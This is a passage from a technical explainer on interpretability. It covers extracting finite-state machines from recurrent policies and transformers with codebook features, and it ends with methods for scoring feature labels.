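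However, two hidden states in the same cluster may move to different clusters when they receive the same symbol. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) notes that a common solution is to keep only the most frequent transition, which leaves the network's unusual behavior out of the diagram. *Fool's Gold* (Kolen, 1993) argues that if tiny differences between hidden states grow over time, coarse measurements can produce a finite-state description of a network that has no finite-state structure.

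Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav took another approach in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017), using L*, an algorithm that learns an automaton by asking a teacher two kinds of question. The network acts as the teacher. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) explains the method clearly. A membership query asks whether the network accepts a string, which takes one run of the network to answer. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton accepts exactly the same strings as the network and, if not, requests a counterexample. There is no general way to answer this, so the method compares the automaton with a coarse partition of the network's hidden states. When the two disagree about a string, the network's output shows which one to refine.

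These methods work well on simple languages, but in *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), extraction became less accurate for most types of network as the grammars became more complex.

They also share a limitation. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) point out in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* that the automaton is separate from the network and is only a proxy for it. It may match the network on every string tested and still differ on an untested one, much as a post-hoc feature can fit the activations without being a unit that the model uses.

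### Putting the discrete states inside the network

Koul and colleagues therefore inserted the discrete states into the network itself. They worked with policies, networks that receive an observation at each step, such as a frame of an Atari game, and choose an action. Their method, quantized bottleneck insertion, starts with an ordinary recurrent policy that is already trained.

They run this policy, record its hidden states and the features it computes from each observation, and fit a separate autoencoder to each set. Each unit in an autoencoder's middle layer can take only the values −1, 0 and 1, and the straight-through estimator passes gradients through the rounding. They then insert the autoencoders into the policy, so that observation features pass through one before reaching the recurrent layer and the hidden state passes through the other before the next step. If both autoencoders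 reconstructed their inputs perfectly, the policy would behave as before.

In practice the reconstructions contain errors, so Koul and colleagues fine-tune the quantized network when its performance drops. They train it to reproduce the probability that the original policy assigned to each action. This was much more stable than training it to copy only the action that policy chose.

The three levels need a suitable activation function. The usual choice for outputs between −1 and 1 is tanh, but its slope near zero is close to 1, so small inputs quickly move away from the middle level. Koul and colleagues use

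φ(x) = 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x)

The slopes of φ's two terms at x = 0 are 1.5 and −1.5, so they cancel and the curve is flat there. For an input of 0.6, tanh gives 0.54, which rounds to 1, while φ gives 0.33, which rounds to 0. Inputs between about −0.8 and 0.8 round to zero with φ, but only those between about −0.55 and 0.55 do with tanh. A unit can therefore settle at zero more easily with φ. Koul and colleagues hoped that a reader could interpret the three levels as negative, absent and positive influence.

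One could in principle train the quantized network from the start, without first training a continuous policy, but Koul and colleagues could not get high-performing networks this way on Atari. Ordinary recurrent networks did learn the games, so the researchers had to find the policy with a continuous network first.

### From a transition table to a minimal machine

The quantized policy is a Moore machine, a finite-state machine in which every state has a fixed output, here an action. Koul and colleagues write it out by running the policy and listing every distinct memory state and every distinct observation that occurs. They then make a table with a row for each state and a column for each observation, and enter the state that followed each combination.

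An example is a toy shooting game with four memory states and three discrete observations. One observation means a target is visible. The other two, "empty 1" and "empty 2", are different quantized versions of an empty screen.

| State | Action | Target | Empty 1 | Empty 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | wait | C | B | A |
| B | wait | C | A | B |
| C | wait | D | A | B |
| D | fire | D | B | A |

Minimisation merges states that produce the same actions for every sequence of observations. It starts by grouping the states by action, which gives {A, B, C} and {D}. When a target appears, A and B move to C, which is in their group, but C moves to D, so C needs its own group. A and B now move to the same groups for every observation, so they merge into one state. The two "empty" columns also lead to the same groups in every row, so those observations merge too.

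The resulting machine is easy to read, with three states and two observations. It waits until the target has been visible for two frames in a row, then fires for as long as the target stays visible. It chooses the same actions as the original table.

### Results on known machines and Atari games

Koul and colleagues first tested the method on tasks for which they knew the correct machine. In one family, the environment moved between four hidden modes and the policy had to name the current mode. Depending on the version, this required the observation, a count of steps, or both. In 11 of 12 runs, the minimised machine was exactly the correct one. In the other run, it had 50 states instead of 10 and was 98% accurate.

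On the Tomita grammars, a memory bottleneck of 16 units gave the known minimal machine for six of the seven. The remaining grammar accepts strings in which the numbers of ones and zeros differ by a multiple of three. Three states are enough, but the extracted machine had 11. The original network was only 99% accurate on that grammar, so some of the extra states may reflect its mistakes. For another grammar, a bottleneck of eight units gave a machine with 115 states, while 16 units gave the correct four.

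Nobody knew in advance what finite-state machines the Atari policies would contain. The table shows the results for a bottleneck with 64 memory units and 400 observation units, one of the four sizes tested.

| Game | Original score | Quantized score | States before minimisation | States after | Observations after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373 | 3 | 10 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
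| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 49 | 33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 100 | 2,621 | 14 | 119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 415 | 1,888 | 8 | 30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,235 | 1,625 | 12 | 29 |

64 units with three levels each have about 3.4 × 10³⁰ possible joint states, but the policies visited at most a few thousand. The policies kept their full score in four of the games. They scored lower in the other two because the autoencoders reconstructed some rare situations badly. In Breakout, for instance, the player has to press the fire button after clearing the first board, and the quantized policy never did.

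The minimal machines also seemed to show how each policy used its memory. In Pong, the observation alone determined the next state, so Koul and colleagues concluded that the policy needed no memory. The Bowling and Freeway machines had only one observation, so their actions could not depend on the screen. The Freeway policy moved up at every step. Koul and colleagues left interpreting the individual states and observations to later work.

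### Does minimisation hide the decisions?

In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021), members of the same group, found that minimal machines were a poor starting point for interpreting the states, because a single state could cover game frames that looked completely different to a person. In the toy game, states A and B might occur at different times, A only at the start and B only between waves of targets. Minimisation merges them because they lead to the same actions, but a person trying to follow the game would want to keep them separate.

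Merging can also add decision points that the original machine did not have. Suppose a machine runs through a fixed cycle of three states, "up", "up" and "down", and receives a different screen at each step. Each state has only one successor, so the screens make no difference. If the two "up" states merge, the combined state stays at "up" after one screen and moves to "down" after another, so the policy now appears to respond to the screen. The merge is possible because the original table has many blanks for combinations of state and screen that never occurred, and the minimisation algorithm that Koul and colleagues used was designed for tables with blanks.

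Something similar seems to have happened in Pong. One of Danesh and colleagues' machines had 383 states before minimisation, and the next state did not depend on the observation in any of them. After minimisation it had three states, and the observation mattered in all three. The small machine looks like a policy that reacts to the screen without using memory, while the large one looks like a memorised sequence of moves. Both fit the recorded games, so the three-state diagram alone does not show which description is right.

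Danesh and colleagues therefore start from the full machine and simplify the drawing without merging decisions. In their interpretable reductions, they replace each unbranched chain of states with a single arrow labeled with the chain's length. They also combine parallel arrows between the same two states, unroll loops that the policy goes round only once per visit, and compress the parts at the start and end of a game where actions have no effect. The remaining states are decision points, where what happens next depends on the observation.

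In one Pong machine, only one decision point remained, from which the machine could enter any of three loops. The observations that led to different loops looked almost identical. Danesh and colleagues traced the difference to the ball's starting position, which varied slightly between odd and even rounds. A map of the pixels that influenced the choice highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles, and this could easily suggest that the policy was aiming.

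They use functional pruning to test whether such a choice matters, that is, whether the policy needs the observation at that point. At each decision point, they remove the least used branch, send the policy down the most used branch instead, and play the game again. If the score does not fall by more than a set tolerance, they leave the branch out and try the next one. Unlike the interpretable reductions, this intervention can change the policy's behaviour.

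| Task | States before | States if minimised | Decision points before pruning | After pruning | Original score | Pruned score | Minimised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 383 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 728 | 21 | 43 | 0 | 3,060 | 3,060 | 3,060 |
| Space Invaders | 1,700 | 30 | 102 | 0 | 1,820 | 1,820 | 1,820 |
| CartPole | 7 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Lunar Lander, smaller bottleneck | 1,426 | 41 | 195 | 184 | 180.4 | 172.2 | 165 |
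| Lunar Lander, larger bottleneck | 1,389 | 19 | 249 | 230 | 204.9 | 197.3 | 147 |

In all seven Atari games, Danesh and colleagues could remove every observation-dependent branch without lowering the score, leaving a fixed list of moves. The same was true of policies trained with R2D2, a stronger algorithm, including one that scored about 10,000 at Ms. Pac-Man.

The games were deterministic, however, so the same moves always produced the same game, and a memorised list of moves was enough to play well. Danesh and colleagues reply that a network could still have learned to use the screen, and that earlier studies of which pixels influenced Atari policies had given the impression that it did. That is a fair point about how easily people misread such studies, but the result is only weak evidence about policies trained in less predictable games. When Danesh and colleagues tried randomised versions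 of Atari, different games passed through largely separate sets of states, and they could not find a machine that was easy to analyse.

The control tasks, which contain randomness, gave more varied results. CartPole, in which a cart has to balance a pole, produced a machine that a person can follow. It pushes the cart left until the pole's velocity passes a threshold, then pushes right. Lunar Lander, in which a craft fires its engines to land, kept more than 90% of its decision points, so its policy did depend on observations. Minimising the machine with the larger bottleneck lowered its score from 204.9 to 147. Minimisation preserves every recorded transition, so the loss probably came from situations missing from the table. This leaves a choice between a small machine that lands less well and one with 230 decision points.

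### How far extraction scales

Later work, mainly aimed at verification, has extended extraction to much larger environments, but mostly with policies that need very little memory. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2020) uses quantized bottleneck insertion to turn a policy into a finite-state controller. A model checker, a program that calculates how a finite system can behave, then computes the probability that the controller meets a requirement. If the controller fails, the method either gives it more memory states or trains the original network further on the situations where it failed. In a navigation task with about 160,000 environment states, a controller with nine memory states had a 0.98 probability of reaching the target without a collision.

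Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, identify three weaknesses in the quantized bottleneck: the number of possible memory states grows exponentially with the number of units, the memory cannot change at random, and the straight-through estimator gives biased gradients. They instead use Gumbel-softmax to train a separate network with a fixed number of memory states to imitate the policy. The resulting controller is again a proxy for the original network, but this matters less for verification because one can deploy the controller itself instead.

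With three memory states, these controllers performed almost as well as the original policies. The probability of success fell from 0.61 to 0.58 in a drone task with 520,000 environment states, and from 0.85 to 0.84 in a pursuit task with 314,000. The limited memory mattered more on harder problems. When one controller had to handle thousands of variants of an environment, it fell further behind the neural policy as that policy improved. The gap disappeared when Hudák and colleagues let the imitating network use continuous memory.

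A controller with three memory states can still be too large for a person to read. The pursuit task has about 158,000 possible observations, so a full table of its controller would have about 474,000 entries, although a model checker can process a table of that size.

*Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) handles inputs from a continuous range by labelling each arrow in the automaton with an interval of numbers. The automata matched the networks perfectly in tests, but they had only one to four states, and the test languages were Tomita grammars and versions of them for decimal numbers.

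Ginn and colleagues used real language data and adapted the network to make extraction easier. They chose a simple recurrent network because earlier studies had found it much harder to extract accurate automata from gated ones, such as LSTMs and GRUs. They also added a penalty that pushes the hidden state toward fixed points. After clustering the hidden states, they split any cluster in which the same symbol led to conflicting results. Across 22 languages, the extracted machines were 38% to 99% accurate at inflecting words, such as turning "run" into "runs". They were only 6% to 60% accurate at converting spelling to pronunciation, partly because the sound of a letter often depends on what follows, as with the "c" in "cat" and "cent", and the network reads only from left to right.

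The machines were also larger than they needed to be. For Cebuano, the extracted machine was exactly as accurate as one a linguist wrote by hand, but it had 280 states and the linguist's had 30.

Some networks seem to develop a finite-state machine on their own during training. Van Rossem and Saxe extracted an automaton after every pass through the data on the odd-or-even task. At first it grew into a tree with a separate state for each training sequence. Around the time the training error reached zero, the states began to merge. Once the automaton was finite, the network gave correct answers on sequences of every length they tested, including 10,000 symbols, though it had trained on sequences of at most 10. All 103,460 pairs of hidden states that merged agreed on every possible future output.

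In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained small recurrent controllers to read and write symbols on an unlimited grid by imitating the visible actions of an expert program. One controller with 4,335 parameters learned from 75 examples to simulate Turing machines, simple abstract computers that can run any algorithm. Papazov and colleagues then extracted finite machines from the trained controllers and proved, rather than only tested, that these carry out addition, multiplication and Turing-machine simulation correctly on inputs of any length.

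The proofs apply to the extracted machines. To extend them to the neural controllers, Papazov and colleagues have to assume that the hidden state will never leave the extracted diagram in future runs or, for a version whose hidden states are probabilities, that it will always stay close enough to the intended state. Their experiments support these assumptions but do not prove them.

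## What happens when every layer of a transformer must pass through a codebook?

A recurrent network carries its memory in one hidden state, so bottlenecks on that state and on the inputs limit the whole network to a finite set of states and inputs. A transformer has no single place to put a bottleneck, because dozens of attention heads and MLP blocks each add their own vector to the residual stream. Tamkin and colleagues therefore gave a separate codebook to every attention head, every MLP block, or both. They released the method, called codebook features, in 2023 and published it at the machine learning conference ICML in 2024.

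### Where the codebooks sit and how they are trained

A codebook replaces each attention head's output before the model projects it into the residual stream, and each MLP block's output just before the model adds it to the stream. The stream itself stays continuous. The largest model trained in the paper has 24 layers with 16 attention heads each, so its attention heads need 384 codebooks. Each codebook has 10,000 codes, for a total of 3.84 million.

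Each codebook outputs the sum of the k codes with the highest cosine similarity to the activation vector. For the activation vector (0.9, 0.2) and the codes (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), the similarities are 0.98, 0.22 and −0.98. With k = 1 the output is (1, 0). With k = 2 it is (1, 1), which is further from the activation vector. Because the rule ranks each code separately, without considering how well the sum fits, training has to adjust the codes so that those often selected together add up to something useful.

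The training loss has two parts:

L = next-token loss + λ · MSE(codebook output, sg(activation vector))

MSE is the mean squared error, sg is the stop-gradient operation, and λ is 1. Tamkin and colleagues needed the second part because cosine similarity ignores length, so the selection rule does not stop the codes from growing, and this growth made training unstable. In the example with k = 2, the gradient of the error is (0.1, 0.8) for both chosen codes. One update with a learning rate of 0.1 moves them to (0.99, −0.08) and (−0.01, 0.92), and their sum moves from (1, 1) to (0.98, 0.84).

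Because of the stop-gradient, this error changes only the codes. The VQ-VAE also has a commitment loss, which pulls the activation vectors towards the codes, but Tamkin and colleagues found that they had to block this pull to avoid damaging the model's abilities. The next-token loss trains the rest of the model and also updates the chosen codes directly. The straight-through estimator passes its gradient back to the earlier layers.

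### A finite-state machine written in digits

Tamkin and colleagues first tested the method on data whose structure they knew. They made a finite-state machine with 100 states, numbered 00 to 99, and gave each state ten randomly chosen, equally likely successors. The model reads a walk through the machine one digit at a time. In the Stanford AI Lab's example, the path 42, 95, 12 becomes the tokens 4, 2, 9, 5, 1, 2. The model must combine two tokens to work out the current state, then predict the two digits of a possible successor.

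The model was a transformer with four layers, four heads per layer and 128-dimensional activations. Each state has ten equally likely successors, which adds ln 10 = 2.30 to the loss over two digits, so the loss cannot fall much below 1.15 per token. The last column of the table gives the share of steps in generated sequences that the machine allows. Picking states at random would score 10%.

| Codebooks | Codes per codebook | Loss | Next-token accuracy | Valid transitions |
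|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.179 | 46.36% | 96.77% |
| Attention only, k = 1 | 2,000 | 1.180 | 46.33% | 96.39% |
| Attention and MLP, k = 1 | 10,000 | 1.269 | 45.27% | 63.65% |
| Attention and MLP, k = 4 | 2,000 | 1.204 | 46.04% | 76.32% |
| Attention and MLP, k = 16 | 20,000 | 1.183 | 46.32% | 91.53% |
| Attention and MLP, k = 128 | 20,000 | 1.178 | 46.38% | 95.82% |

Quantizing the attention heads had almost no effect on performance. Quantizing the MLP blocks as well was much harder, and the model needed 128 codes at a time to come close to the original. For their analysis, Tamkin and colleagues chose the k = 1 model with codebooks everywhere. It is the easiest to read because each codebook has exactly one active code, but more than a third of the transitions it generates are invalid. Next-token accuracy barely reflects these errors because it measures only the model's top guess,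 while a generated transition is invalid whenever the model samples an impossible digit.

In the last three MLP blocks, some codes, called state codes, fire on the second digit of one particular state. For example, code 2543 in one block fires on the 0 of state 40. Other codes fire on a particular first digit after a particular state, such as a 9 after 42. The machine allows 686 of these state-plus-digit combinations, because a state's ten successors begin with about seven different digits on average. The vectors that the codes replace have only 128 entries, too few to give each state and each combination its own entry.

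Tamkin and colleagues then used the state codes as classifiers. A code's precision is the share of its firings that occur in the right state, and its recall is the share of that state's occurrences on which it fires. They compared each code with the neuron that had the highest precision when its threshold was set to match the code's recall. The codes averaged 97.1% precision and the best neurons 70.5%, but the comparison included only codes that already seemed to track a state. Other codes in the same model fired on no pattern that the researchers could find, and some fired on all states beginning with the same digit, such as 51, 52 and 53, although these states have nothing else in common.

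In the k = 1 model, Tamkin and colleagues also replaced the active code with one for another state, ran the rest of the network, and measured how far its predictions were from the correct ones for the new state. Across 500 random transitions, replacing the state codes in the MLP blocks moved the predictions most of the way to the new state. Replacing the state-plus-digit codes made them almost identical to the new state's predictions. Changing the codes in a single MLP block, or in all the attention heads, had a much smaller effect. The likely reason is that several MLP blocks write the state to the residual stream, so changing one leaves the old state in the others' contributions.

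### Why different states share a code

Several states often activated the same code, so the codes divided up the states less neatly than the precision figure suggests. Tamkin and colleagues call a code pure if it fires for only one state, or for only one combination of state and digit. Purity was very high in the earliest layer they measured and fell in later ones. Over 10,240 test sequences, the four MLP blocks, from first to last, used 11, 1,027, 943 and 247 of their 10,000 codes. The first block used so few because it receives only the current digit, as the attention and MLP blocks in each layer run in parallel. The last block handles 100 states and 686 state-digit combinations with 247 codes, so it must give the same code to about three combinations on average.

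States that shared a code tended to have similar next-token distributions. Suppose 95 is the only successor of state 42 that begins with 9, and 85 is the only successor of state 17 that begins with 8. Then the next digit must be 5 after both 4, 2, 9 and 1, 7, 8, even though the model is in a different situation each time.

The training loss rewards only correct predictions, so using separate codes for the two situations helps only if a later computation depends on the difference. No such computation follows the last MLP block, whose output at each token affects only the prediction of the next token. Attention heads at later tokens can still use the output of earlier MLP blocks, so merging two states there might remove information that the model needs. This fits the suggestion by Tamkin and colleagues that codes merge as the network moves from identifying the state to forming its prediction.

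Minimising a Moore machine also merges states, but only if all their future outputs match, whereas a code in the last layer can merge two situations that share only the next digit.

*Learning Cognitive Maps from Transformer Representations for Efficient Planning* (Dedieu, Lehrach and colleagues, 2024) reports the same effect with a different design. Its transformer has a codebook after the last layer and predicts what an agent will observe as it walks around a room. The room is a 15 × 20 grid with only four different observations, so many squares look alike. When trained to predict only the next observation, the model failed to separate squares with identical neighbours. Dedieu and colleagues then trained it to predict the next three observations from the next three actions, which forces each code to carry more information about the surroundings. With this change, or a related one in which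 the model predicts its own next code, the codes nearly recovered the layout of the room.

A shared code can therefore have a clear meaning that is hard to see from the inputs that activate it. The code in the example activates on "42 then 9" and "17 then 8", so it might seem polysemantic, but its effect on the output shows that it means "the next digit is 5".

### What the bottleneck costs a language model

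Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained language models with codebooks. The smaller one has one layer and 21 million parameters, and they trained it on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by a language model. Its next-token accuracy was 59.27% after fine-tuning without codebooks, 57.91% with codebooks at the attention heads (k = 8), and 59.47% with codebooks at the MLP block (k = 100).

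The larger model was Pythia 410M, which has 410 million parameters and was fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles from the WikiText-103 dataset. The last column of the table gives the total number of codes active at each token across all 24 layers.

| Model | Loss | Next-token accuracy | Active codes per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M, no codebooks | 2.41 | 50.52% | – |
| 160M, no codebooks | 2.72 | 46.75% | – |
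| 410M, attention, k = 8 | 2.74 | 46.68% | 3,072 |
| 410M, attention, k = 64 | 2.55 | 48.44% | 24,576 |
| 410M, MLP, k = 100 | 3.03 | 42.47% | 2,400 |
| 410M, MLP in 16 groups, k = 64 each | 2.57 | 48.46% | 24,576 |

The model they went on to interpret, with k = 8 at the attention heads, predicts about as well as an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. So the bottleneck reduced accuracy roughly as much as removing three fifths of the parameters would. The model's MLP blocks have no codebooks and still add ordinary continuous vectors to the residual stream, so the codes describe only part of what each layer does.

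The MLP blocks were again harder to quantize, and raising k brought diminishing returns. Tamkin and colleagues got a better result by cutting each MLP output of 1,024 numbers into 16 pieces and giving each piece its own codebook, as in product quantization. They trained this grouped version with a ten times higher learning rate for the codes, which raised its accuracy by 4% to 5%, so the comparison with the plain MLP version isn't quite like for like. The two most accurate codebook models both have 24,576 active codes per token, the same as the count of numbers in the vectors they replaced. Each code is simpler than a real number because it is only on or off, but a reader still has just as many items to follow.

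In a summary for the research organisation FAR AI, Tamkin and colleagues write that the bottleneck usually lowers next-token accuracy by less than 5%. The drop is less than five percentage points for every codebook model in the table except the plain MLP version, which loses eight points. But relative to the original accuracy, the k = 8 attention model loses 7.6%.

Codebooks also slow the model down, because every attention head must compare its output with 10,000 codes at every token. In the larger model, this takes about 246 million multiplications per token. On one A100 graphics processor, a plain implementation slowed it from 14.8 to 4.6 tokens per second. Using FAISS, a library for finding similar vectors quickly, raised the speed to 7.2. A model with 70 million parameters ran at 57.5 tokens per second without codebooks, 27.9 with a plain implementation and 37.4 with FAISS. Wider codebooks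 would require more computation unless the search became more efficient.

### What happens without fine-tuning the whole model

Tamkin and colleagues removed parts of the training method to see which ones mattered. All the models compared here have codebooks only at the attention heads. The figures are next-token accuracies, except in the finite-state row, which gives valid transitions.

| Model | Full method | Random starting weights | Model frozen, codes trained on next-token loss | Model frozen, codes trained only to reconstruct |
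|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 57.91% | 55.67% | 47.08% | 51.73% |
| Finite-state machine | 96.39% | 52.35% | 58.48% | 43.44% |
| WikiText-103 | 46.16% | 38.53% | 31.22% | 28.35% |

Freezing the model makes performance much worse in every row. In the last column, the codes are fitted after the fact to activation vectors from the original network, which loses more than four tenths of its accuracy on WikiText-103 when it has to run on them. The original activations evidently do not already cluster around a few thousand positions per head that the codes could pick out, so training has to reorganise the network around the codebooks.

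The models that started from random weights also did worse, but they had far less total training, since the others started from a pretrained model. Their scores do not show that a codebook transformer trained from scratch for long enough would fail. Tamkin and colleagues did not tune the settings for each variant, which may explain odd results such as the TinyStories row, where codes trained only to reconstruct beat codes trained on the next-token loss itself.

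Most codes in the finite-state model were dead by the end of training, and the attention heads used between 40 and 3,071 of their 10,000 codes. But starting with smaller codebooks lowered accuracy, so the spare codes seem to help during training even if the finished model never uses them. Initializing the codes at k-means cluster centres did not help here, although it had kept far more codes alive in the image classifier described earlier.

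### What the language-model codes respond to

Tamkin and colleagues interpreted the codes by collecting passages where each one fired. In the WikiText model, they found codes for months that follow a preposition, names beginning with B, years from 2000 onwards, units of area, and evaluative words such as "successfully". The TinyStories model had codes for fire, negative emotions, and dialogue addressed to "you". Some codes fired next to the relevant word rather than on it. A code for fighting fired on "the" but not on the "quarrel" beside it, perhaps because the network stores information at nearby tokens and retrieves it later by attention.

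They compared codes with neurons again, this time using regular expressions (search patterns for text). They picked codes in the larger model that seemed to have simple meanings and wrote a pattern for each one. For a code that seemed to represent years, for example, the pattern was a 2 followed by three more digits. They treated the pattern's matches as the correct answers and measured the precision of the code and of the best neuron at the same recall. The codes had over 30% higher precision on average.

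This comparison favours the codes, because the researchers chose the features by looking at what codes detect. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge a possible bias and reply that they searched every neuron for the best match. That search gives the neurons their highest possible scores on these features, but it does not correct the choice of features. If the researchers had instead written patterns for the neurons with the simplest meanings and searched for the best matching codes, the result might well have been reversed. The patterns are also imperfect. For example, the one for countries covers only some countries and spellings, which lowers the measured precision of both codes and neurons.

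The experiment also leaves out the codes that have no simple meaning. Tamkin and colleagues could interpret most codes in their single-layer models, but they report, without giving a percentage, that many codes in larger models had no comprehensible interpretation. The Stanford AI Lab account describes these codes as uninterpretable "at a glance" and leaves open whether more human effort or better training would help. Larger codebooks might give more features a code of their own. Codes that regularly fire together might also represent a single feature, but then the reader would have to interpret combinations after all.

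### Steering the topic

To test whether the language-model codes affect the output, Tamkin and colleagues looked for topic codes. They selected codes that fired on more than half the tokens of some passage and kept those that also seemed to fire on other passages about the same topic. They then switched these codes on at every token of a prompt and the generated text.

They did this in two ways. In each attention head that had a topic code, they replaced either the least similar of the eight active codes with the topic code, or all eight with copies of it. The table gives the share of the WikiText model's texts that mentioned the topic.

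| Topic | No steering | One code replaced | All eight replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 2.5% | 55.0% | 75.0% |
| Football | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| Films | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90.0% |
| Songs | 20.0% | 32.5% | 85.0% |

The football result required changes in only eight of the model's 384 attention heads. The codes were active from the start, but the topic often appeared many words into the text, where it made sense. With its video game codes switched on, the model continued the opening "The war was fought" by describing a game and its reception by critics. In the TinyStories model, replacing one code per head raised mentions of dragons from 2.5% to 65% and of flowers from 0% to 90%. The abstract of the ICML version also reports steering the gender of pronouns.

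These strong effects show that the codes influence the topic of the text rather than only correlating with it. However, the scoring was lenient. A text counted as about video games if it contained the word "game", so one about a football game would have passed. All the percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 texts per condition. Tamkin and colleagues did not measure how steering affected writing quality, but they note that the steered stories were often incoherent.

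The strongest results also come from replacing all eight codes with copies of one code. The layer would not produce this output by itself, because a codebook with k = 8 always selects eight different codes. Replacing only one code keeps the output closer to normal, but this had a much weaker effect on the WikiText model for films and songs. Tamkin and colleagues see an advantage over steering an ordinary model by adding a vector to its activations, because a code has a fixed length and the user need not search for the right strength. The user still chooses a strength when deciding between one copy and eight, though the choice is much coarser, and they did not compare the two approaches directly.

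### Replications and extensions

No other group appears to have published a replication of the language-model results or a version with codebooks throughout a model larger than 410 million parameters. The project's public code last changed in February 2024, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms. Later researchers have mostly reused the codebook but changed where it goes or when it applies.

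In the most direct extension, *CodeUnlearn*, Wu, Dossou and Liu (2024) used codes to make a translation model forget a topic. They trained T5-small, a small text-to-text transformer, to translate books from English to French, with a single codebook of 25,000 codes in the third layer of its encoder. They placed the codebook after the addition to the residual stream so that information could not bypass the codes at that point. They used k = 8 because they considered the loss of performance at k = 1 too large.

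To remove a word such as "love", they compared sentences containing it with copies that used another word instead. They then deleted every code that fired significantly more often on the originals, without retraining the model. For "love", they deleted 207 codes, or 0.8% of the codebook. The table shows the damage to translation quality, measured by BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation. 0% means no damage, and 100% means the model lost everything it gained from training on the task.

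| Deleted topic | Codes deleted | Damage to sentences with the topic | Damage to other sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Captain" | 137 | 72% | 10% |
| "White" | 179 | 157% | 10% |
| "Love" | 207 | 113% | 38% |
| "Julien" | 255 | 113% | 66% |
| "Wish" | 217 | 145% | 88% |

Deleting a topic's codes always hurt performance on that topic more than on other text, so the codes separate topics to some extent. Wu and colleagues describe the effect on other text as minimal, which fits the results for "captain" and "white" but not for "wish" or "Julien". After they deleted 133 codes for the name Julien, the model translated a sentence about him as one about a "M. Rochester" instead of just omitting the name.

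Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025) object in *Self-Ablating Transformers* that codebooks change the model's architecture and slow it down, and that the evidence for their interpretability is mainly qualitative. The last objection is slightly unfair to the precision and steering experiments, but fair for most of the language-model codes, for which Tamkin and colleagues offer only examples. Ferrao and colleagues instead train a small story-writing transformer with a restriction that lets only the k most relevant neurons and attention units through in each block. They remove the restriction after training, so the finished model runs as fast as an ordinary one. They report smaller circuits and more specialised neurons than in a normally trained model, but also more activity overall, and the finished model has no bottleneck to limit how many units a reader has to follow.

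Results outside language are less encouraging. Eaton, Balloch and colleagues (2024) trained agents with vector quantization in the survival game Crafter and found that the codes were inconsistent and did little to separate concepts (*The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited*).

Other recent work fits codebooks to an already trained language model, which leaves the model unchanged but doesn't guarantee that the model computes with the codes. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) reports that two sentences with the same label shared 2.1 to 7.6 times as many codes as two sentences with different labels and comparable vocabulary. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) updates its codebook with moving averages and revives codes unused for a set time. After training, it reassigns every token to a code and computes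 a new vector for each concept, because the learned codes still reflect activations from earlier in training.

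## How do researchers measure whether a code has been understood?

A label such as "months after a preposition" is a guess about when a code fires. Tamkin and colleagues gave only a label and some example passages for most of their language-model codes. Researchers can test such guesses in several ways, most of them developed for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The tests also work on codes and neurons, because they mainly require a record of where each unit fires. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) combines eight evaluations and is now the standard benchmark for SAEs.

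### Reading the strongest examples

The simplest method is to run the network on a lot of text, collect the passages that activate a unit most strongly, and describe what they have in common. This leaves out passages that activate the unit weakly, perhaps for a different reason, and passages that fit the description but don't activate it.

A feature can get a bad label even when the label is based on the passages that activate it most strongly. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) lists a feature whose top three passages contain "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The feature fires on the token "Stark", but a language model labelled it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

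### AutoInterp

AutoInterp measures how well a description of a unit predicts when the unit fires. A language model reads passages where the unit fires and writes the description. A judge, usually also a language model, then uses the description to predict whether the unit fires in each of several new passages. The AutoInterp score is the share of correct predictions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) base each description on up to 15 passages and test it on 50 passages where the unit fires and 50 where it does not.

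Suppose the label is "months after a preposition" and the test has 20 new passages, ten of which activate the code.

| | Judge predicts firing | Judge predicts silence |
|---|---|---|
| Code fires | 8 | 2 |
| Code is silent | 1 | 9 |

The judge is right 8 + 9 = 17 times, so the score is 17/20 = 0.85. Guessing at random would score about 0.5.

Accuracy is misleading when the unit fires rarely. If the 20 passages are a random sample of ordinary text, the code might fire in only one. A judge that always predicts silence is then right 19 times and scores 0.95, although it has learned nothing from the label. A judge that finds the one firing passage and raises one false alarm also scores 0.95. The F1 score separates the two:

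F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

F1 combines precision and recall, and it doesn't count correct predictions of silence. The first judge has no hits, so its F1 is 0. The second has one hit, one false alarm and no misses, so its F1 is 2/3.

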